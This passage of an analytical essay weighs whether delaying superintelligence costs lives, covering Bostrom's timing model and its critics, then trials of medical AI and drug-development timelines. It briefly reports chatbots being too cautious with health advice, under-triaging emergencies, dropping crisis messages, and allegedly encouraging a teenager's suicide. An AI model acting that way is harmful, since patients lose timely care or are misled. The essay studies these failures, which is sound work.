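The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it.

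This argument can be reversed if, as some people think, dying at 30 is a tragedy but someone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best wait is much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

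### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the model assumes that safety research moves at a constant speed. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he roughly means the system that could be launched. Researchers could then test that system instead of guessing from weaker models, and could also use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

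In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI already exists. The risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rate drops to 5%. By then a risk of 20% has fallen to about 10%, and a risk of 50% to about 26%. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years, and the launch still has about a one in three chance of killing everyone.

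Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could speed up the arrival of AGI. In one example, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% and safety research reduces that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. People now alive would do best to build AGI immediately, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it as they work. Under the best plan, developers launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one example, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response.

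Amodei wants an extra year or two before models become critically powerful, while on Bostrom's assumptions that time would improve safety more if developers used it after the system was finished. But pausing may be hard by then. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. The system might also do harm while researchers are studying it.

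Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If it exempts national security, the work may move into military projects with less oversight. If computer chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Badly designed rules could slow useful products without making dangerous systems safer. A temporary pause could also become permanent, a fear Grace dismisses.

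How likely these problems are depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer than it should. A worldwide ban might be the hardest to end, because there would be nowhere left to continue the work, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of power. He is more open to a short-term agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

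### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), reached almost the opposite conclusion. It argued that if future people count as much as present ones, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than developing technology quickly. A delay of some years loses a tiny part of a future that could last for billions of years, but extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that speed matters much more if only existing people count, as they do in the later paper, so the two papers are consistent.

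Critics think the conclusion therefore depends on which view one takes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, so its implications are worth working out. Another commenter replied that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality, and that the result would probably have been extinction or at least much slower growth. Bostrom has also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

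Even a modest concern for the distant future changes the answer. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years gives people now alive an average of about 910 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait between 19 and 20 years. The chance that the launch kills everyone would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

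### The 1,400 years and other ways to live longer

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which some critics call arbitrary, would hardly affect the timing. If a successful launch let people live for a million years, the best wait in the same example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Lowering the figure would matter much more. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the best wait would be 19.5 years, and the launch should not happen until the risk had fallen to about 6%. The important assumption is that superintelligence would stop people from ageing and that everyone would get the treatment.

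The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Critics object that a few people could use superintelligence to rule over everyone else permanently, or that an AI could keep people alive in terrible conditions. If such outcomes are at all likely, the tolerable risk is lower than Bostrom estimates.

Another objection is that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a strong reason to wait. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at less risk to themselves than waiting ten years carries today. In his example with AGI already built and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if everyone's death rate falls to its lowest level before the launch, and to almost 15 if the discount rate is also lower.

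But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap given how detailed his model of safety research is. He has told critics that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

### Who agrees to the operation

If a company launches superintelligence, people who would rather have kept their remaining 40 years face the same risk as those who wanted to gamble, and nobody can refuse it the way a heart patient can refuse surgery.

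One of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaints about Bostrom's paper is that it does not mention consent, which shocks him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. No survey supports this guess, but it is plausible, and if it is right, the model misses something most people care about.

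Bostrom had answered a similar objection on LessWrong. He said that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are not especially legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not show that a company may act on the result.

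Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him use striking phrases in favour of speed and then, if anyone objects, say that he was only exploring one moral view. The paper states that it does not support any particular policy. But Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a prominent supporter of faster AI, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration, so at least some readers have taken the paper as advice.

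### What economists have found

The economist Charles Jones modelled the same trade-off with money included. In his model, a society decides how long to use AI that makes it richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. Rich people gain little from more money and lose everything by dying, so wealth alone may justify only a small risk. If AI also makes people live longer, the tolerable risk is much higher, because extra years keep their value better than extra money does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

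In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from a maximum risk instead of calculating how much risk is worth taking. He asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below that maximum and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up. He uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed for 18 months.

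In Gan's scenario, a company could use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follow its original AI development schedule one year late. By then its computing power would have grown enough that an eighth of it could do the work that half would have done before, so the rest could go to more safety research. In the version he examines most closely, the total chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

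The company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, but below 57% no rule could keep them. Nobody has measured this productivity, which plays the same role as the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's model, so Gan's guarantee and Bostrom's best date both depend on a guess.

The two models also differ on whether the best delay is achievable. Gan's main assumption amounts to risk falling by about 65% a year. With that figure and a starting risk of 75%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of more than three years, but the rival in Gan's model would catch up after one year.

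### Why ordinary hospital AI does not supply the benefit

Bostrom's high thresholds depend on a treatment that stops ageing. Software that detects strokes or writes up consultations will not do that. If such products added a year to everyone's life on average, which would be a huge achievement, people would have 41 years left instead of 40, and the now-or-never threshold would be 1 − 40/41, or about 2.4%, instead of 97%.

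Even that small threshold would be too generous, because hospitals can use these products without anyone launching superintelligence.

In the model, better hospital AI is a reason to wait longer to launch superintelligence, because fewer people would die during each year of delay. If it reduced the yearly death rate in the simplified formula from 2.5% to 2%, the best wait with a starting risk of 50% would rise from about nine years to 11, and the risk at launch would fall from 20% to about 17%.

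## What trials show about AI in patient care

The argument that restricting AI leads to deaths assumes that AI will prevent deaths that medicine otherwise would not. For future cures this is a forecast, but researchers can test it for the AI that doctors and patients already use. They have found benefits, mostly in how clinicians work, but little evidence so far that patients live longer.

### Why accurate software may not help patients

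Many studies of medical AI measure only its accuracy on stored data. Researchers run the software on old scans or records with known answers and count how often it is right. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of software that warns of sepsis, and only three looked at what happened to patients.

A model's accuracy on old records can be misleading. Epic's sepsis model did much worse when researchers counted only warnings given before doctors suspected sepsis, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

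To benefit from AI, a clinician has to notice its advice, believe it when it is correct and ignore it when it is wrong. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, so the doctors who could use it had good advice available but gained little from it.

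Better decisions may not improve health, because some patients would have recovered anyway and others have diseases that doctors cannot treat well. Clinical Trials Arena describes a randomised trial of an AI tool that gives doctors feedback on their treatment of sepsis. Doctors with the tool met the American standard for sepsis care 82.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for doctors without it. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could have missed all but a very large effect on deaths.

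Trials big enough to measure deaths are rare. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol writes that he and a colleague had reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, and that none had deaths as its main outcome. Most measured something easier to count, such as polyps found in the colon. Topol was writing in 2024 because a trial from Taiwan had just become the first to use deaths as its main outcome.

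### Alerts about patients who may die

Taiwanese researchers tested software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and predicts which hospital patients are likely to die. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports the results for 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. The software warned the doctor if a patient in the alert group had a worrying ECG. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients.

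The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, is a 1% to 30% reduction in the risk of death. Most of the benefit was among patients the software rated high-risk, and doctors gave those patients more intensive care.

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, praised its design but told the American Heart Association that the benefit may have come from the extra time clinicians spent with some patients. If so, a much simpler alert might work as well. Many hospitals already use a score that adds up points for a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other signs, and staff call for help when the total is high. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review, found that such scores were associated with 21% lower odds of death, although most of the studies were weak. A hospital that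 already uses a score might gain less from the Taiwanese software than the trial suggests. Several of the trial's authors have a financial interest in the software, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

Another randomised trial of AI that reads hospital patients' ECGs found no effect on deaths. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, the software looked for hearts that pump weakly, which doctors confirm with an ultrasound scan. Doctors ordered the scan for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the control group, and the alerts were unlikely to save lives if they didn't change what doctors did. In the AI group 4.3% of patients died, compared with 4.5% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

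The same Taiwanese research group ran both of these trials and a third, in which AI recognised a type of heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The median time from arrival in the emergency department to reopening the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. Quick treatment is known to matter for these patients, so the reduction probably helped some of them, but the figure does not measure survival.

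The best-known result on sepsis comes from a weaker kind of study. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University, after hospitals had used it in more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. News reports presented this as a fall in deaths of nearly 20%.

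But nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, or to patients who are easier to help. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but could do so only for what the records contained. The software raised an alert for every patient in both groups, so the comparison is a better test of responding quickly than of having the software. Scientific American reports that Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company behind the system.

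*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 patients on general wards whom the software flagged. The researchers put patients in the AI group if clinicians reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, and in the usual-care group if not. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the AI group, at 1.06% against 2.07%. The grouping may explain part of this gap, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would seem to count as usual care. Researchers have since published a plan for a randomised trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, which should avoid this problem.

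### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is probably the strongest evidence for AI in routine care. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and rated each mammogram's risk, so that one radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the rest. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

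Finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents worse ones later, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due. Radiologists either missed them or they grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

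That is a reduction of 12%, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an established benefit. However, the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI was not worse by more than 20%, but they did not show that it was better on this outcome. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

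The trial's percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 women had cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, and the earlier diagnosis may or may not matter. Others may have had cancers that grew too slowly to ever cause illness, and so been treated unnecessarily. It will take years of follow-up to tell how many women were in each group. About 1.5% of healthy women had a false alarm, both with AI and without it.

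### What the Swedish result would mean for England

England also has two readers for each mammogram, so its current practice is similar to what the Swedish method was tested against. The table shows estimates of what would happen if England's national programme adopted the Swedish method.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened each year | 2 million | Approximate size of England's programme |
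| Interval cancers avoided per 1,000 women | 0.21 | 1.76 minus 1.55 |
| Interval cancers avoided | 420 | 2,000 × 0.21 |
| Added risk of dying when a cancer is found between screenings | 10 percentage points | Illustrative assumption |
| Deaths avoided for each year of screening | 42 | 420 × 0.10 |

On these figures, a rule that delayed adoption by a year would lead to about 42 more deaths, which is less than half of one per cent of the roughly 9,500 women who die of breast cancer in England each year. The confidence interval ranges from 123 more deaths to 63 fewer. The delay would reduce deaths if the AI made outcomes slightly worse.

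The estimate assumes that the software works as well on English women as on Swedish women, and that catching a cancer at screening lowers its risk of death to that of other cancers found at screening. It also does not account for the longer gap between screenings in England, three years instead of about two. More interval cancers appear in a longer gap, so the benefit could be larger. Every part of Deloitte's estimate of about 400,000 lives saved a year in Europe has similar uncertainties.

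The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain than the saving in lives. Where radiologists are scarce, they could use that time to read other patients' scans sooner, though the trial did not measure how much good that would do.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes without being asked.

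In the first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Robert Korom of Penda and colleagues report that officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They estimated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But the reviewers judged the care mostly from the officers' notes, which the assistant also improved, so some of the apparent gain may have been better record-keeping.

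A randomised trial followed between April and July 2025, again with GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

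Those raw figures slightly favour the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). This amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true figure could be anything from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

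Reviewers were more likely to judge the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officers had the assistant. But there was no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs, the use of antibiotics for fever, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

The effect may have been small partly because most of the patients had infections or other short illnesses, which often get better whatever the officer does. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, so there was less to improve than in a typical clinic. And the officers often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72%.

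An earlier study of the system, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), examined whether it removed risks already present in officers' notes. The system removed them completely in 118 visits (8%). Officers adopted helpful and harmful suggestions at different rates. The researchers wanted local safeguards and a trial before drawing conclusions about patients.

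Only six patients died during the randomised trial. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The lack of a difference in this trial is therefore weak evidence about whether AI increases or reduces deaths.

The assistant might still be worth having. It cost four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, though these figures leave out the cost of building and running the system. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that would not be enough if officers continued to ignore it.

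### Chatbots without a clinician

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom has no clinician to catch a mistake. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 British adults. They gave each person a written scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine.

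When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. Both groups chose the wrong course of action more than half the time, at about the same rate.

The conversations help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers studied closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in almost the same words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

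heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* quotes experts who call it somewhat misleading to compare the models' scores when tested alone with their scores when ordinary people used them, because specialists probably wrote the questions for the tests without users. This does not affect the comparison with the control group. A better objection is that the participants only imagined having the symptoms, and someone who is really ill might describe them more fully. All three models are also old.

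Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. They report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. This widely known figure comes from only four written cases: two versions of an asthma attack and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers ran each case 16 times with small changes, such as the patient's race. Of the 33 wrong answers, 28 were about asthma. ChatGPT Health made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

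Their finding on suicide may be more worrying. A message offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal test results to the same description.

OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people usually use ChatGPT Health. The researchers had required it to choose one of four letters and had not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues repeated the test on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable where they worked.

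On the four emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original wording. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models were given the patient's wording but had to answer with a letter. In every free answer that counted as a failure, the model told the patient to see someone the same day, but the scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours".

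So 52% is not a good estimate of the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. But not all of the free answers were harmless, since advice to see a doctor later that day may be too slow for someone whose inhaler has stopped working.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each model gave only 50 answers in these cases, so the ranking is rough.

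Models can also be too cautious. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes tests of several models, including GPT-5. Most of the models always told people to see a professional, even when self-care would have been safe. This is less dangerous than missing an emergency, but with hundreds of millions of users it could fill many appointments with healthy people.

These tests of newer models leave out the human user, where Bean and colleagues found the largest loss. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did include users in a Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They asked 802 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either a purpose-built assistant or a plain chatbot that ran on the same model. Clinicians and patients both rated the purpose-built assistant more highly. However, both groups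 used AI, and the researchers did not measure anyone's health. The patients' ratings also had no significant correlation with the clinicians', so a satisfied user may not have had good advice.

Direct evidence of harm comes only from individual cases. Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues (2025) described a 60-year-old man who wanted to stop eating table salt and replaced it with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later he was paranoid and hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation but thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

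Such cases show that chatbots can contribute to serious harm, but not how often they do. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health. If one in a million of them came to serious harm, that would be 300 people a week. If it persuaded one in a million to get help in time, that would also be 300 people a week. No study has counted either group.

### Overreliance, lost skills and faulty devices

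The Kenyan officers often ignored good advice. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

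The harm from automation bias depends on how often the software is wrong. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI despite any such bias, presumably because the software was usually right.

Clinicians may also lose skills that they stop practising. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look inside the colon for growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used AI, they found growths in 25.3% of patients.

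This was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may explain the result. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. Still, a loss of skill is plausible, and short trials of AI would miss it because it takes months to appear. The loss would do the most harm if the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it.

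Some devices turn out to be faulty after they go on sale. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. A recall can mean anything from a software update to taking the product off the market. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices that went on sale without being tested on patients were more likely to be recalled.

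These figures do not show how many patients the faults harmed, and many recalls may have come before anyone was hurt. They also exclude faults that nobody has noticed. But they can be compared with the earlier example, in which one of ten new products was faulty. About 6% of the devices had at least one recall, though far fewer would have had a fault that could kill.

### Deaths from diagnostic error

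People who want faster adoption of medical AI often cite deaths from wrong or late diagnoses. In the largest widely quoted figure for the United States, David Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities a year. They multiplied the number of people who get each of a set of dangerous diseases by the share whose diagnosis doctors miss or delay, then by the share of those patients who suffer serious harm, and scaled the result up to all diseases. Their plausible range for deaths and disabilities together is 598,000 to just over a million.

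If the estimate is right, diagnostic error is involved in about one in eight American deaths. Other methods give much lower numbers. Lucian Leape and colleagues estimated in 2002 that diagnostic errors kill between 40,000 and 80,000 hospital patients a year. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues (2020) pooled studies in which doctors reviewed the records of patients who died in hospital. They estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year from errors of every kind, and only about 7,000 among people who would otherwise have lived for more than three months. The estimates differ partly because Newman-Toker and colleagues include patients outside hospital. Much of the remaining difference comes from how each team decided whether an error had caused a death, which is hard to judge when the patient was already very ill.

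A fourth figure, 250,000 deaths a year, comes from a 2016 article by Martin Makary and Michael Daniel. It covers all medical errors, including mistakes in surgery and with drugs, though people sometimes cite it as the number of deaths from diagnostic error alone.

These numbers are not estimates of how many lives AI would save. Some errors happen because a patient never saw a doctor or a test result was lost, and software that interprets symptoms would not prevent those. Some patients with a missed lung cancer would have died even with a prompt diagnosis. To prevent an error, AI also has to be in use at the right moment and give the right answer, and the clinician has to accept it. AI will also introduce some errors of its own.

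If AI reached half of American patients and prevented 16% of diagnostic errors among them, the figure from the first Kenyan study, it would prevent 8% of the deaths, assuming deaths fell in line with errors. That is about 30,000 a year on Newman-Toker's estimate and fewer than 1,800 on Rodwin's figure of 22,000. Even the lower number would be worthwhile. But the 16% comes from GPT-4o in clinics that mostly treat infections, and when researchers tested nearly the same assistant in a randomised trial, they could not show that it reduced treatment failures.

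## Whether restricting general AI would delay new treatments

The trials in hospitals and clinics test AI that already exists, but most hopes for large medical gains depend on treatments that nobody has found yet. A restriction would lead to deaths from the lack of those treatments only if it delayed them. Whether it would delay them depends on which parts of drug development AI can shorten, and on whether restricting frontier AI would hold back the AI that shortens them.

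### From target to approval

Making a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter it until it is strong enough and reaches the right part of the body. After animal tests, the drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, usually in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

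Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the times and success rates below in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The last column lists where AI helps now.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a compound that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% | Designing and screening molecules |
| Turn it into a promising lead | 1.5 years | 75% | Predicting which changes will help |
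| Refine the lead into a candidate drug | 2 years | 85% | Cutting the number of compounds to make |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Predicting some kinds of toxicity |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | 54% | Choosing doses |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | 34% | Finding suitable patients |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 70% | Finding suitable patients |
| Review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% | Drafting documents |
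| Whole process | 13.5 years | 4% | |

These figures are old, but newer ones are no better. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020 only 7.9% of drugs entering phase I were eventually approved, and that those approvals took 10.5 years from the start of phase I.

Most of the time AI saves is in the first five and a half years of development, before anyone takes the drug. After that, the pace depends on patients. A trial of whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease over 18 months takes at least 18 months plus recruitment time, however good the software is. Most drugs fail in Phase II, often because the compound acts on its target as intended but patients don't get better.

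### Faster discovery and better candidates

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to reach patients, four for discovery and eight for testing and review. If AI halves the discovery time, the drug arrives two years sooner. Even if discovery took no time, testing and review would still take eight years.

Raising the success rate can matter more. Suppose companies bring one new candidate for a disease into trials each year, and one in ten works. On average, nine fail before one succeeds, so the successful candidate enters trials nine years after the first. If AI doubles the success rate to one in five, the average delay falls to four years.

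| | Discovery | Wait for a candidate that works | Testing and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 4 years | 9 years | 8 years | 21 years |
| AI halves discovery time | 2 years | 9 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| AI doubles the success rate | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Both | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 14 years |

A restriction would usually delay a drug by less than it delays the model. Say a new model would halve discovery time, and a government holds it back for a year. Chemists do not stop work in the meantime. They finish one of their four years at the old speed, and then the model cuts the remaining three to one and a half. Discovery takes two and a half years instead of two, so the one-year restriction has cost six months. If the model makes the work s times as fast,

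delay to the drug = delay to the model × (1 − 1/s)

If general AI made medical research ten times faster, restricting it for one year would delay new treatments by nearly 11 months. If it only helped with discovery, drugs already in trials would not be delayed, so patients would see no difference for about eight years.

The formula does not cover treatments that nobody would find without the new model, because the restriction would delay them by its full length. It also does not cover a model that improves the success rate, because each year without that model, another year's candidates would enter trials with the old chance of success.

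### AI-designed drugs in human trials

There is little evidence on the success rates of AI-discovered drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of these drugs had finished phase I and 21 had succeeded. That is much better than the usual rate of about half, and suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. In phase II, only four of ten succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase II rate could be anything from about 12% to 74%, so nobody can yet tell whether AI picks better targets.

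Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months. Results from a phase II trial in 71 patients came out in 2025, more than four years later. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety, so the drug still needed a larger trial.

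Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. It was designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning from the software company Schrödinger, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that it had beaten a placebo in two phase III trials. But BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in phase II in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

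These drugs all came from specialised software, and the companies chose them before today's general models existed. They are good evidence that AI can help make medicines, but we can infer little from them about how much a pause on frontier models would delay new treatments.

### Designing proteins with general models

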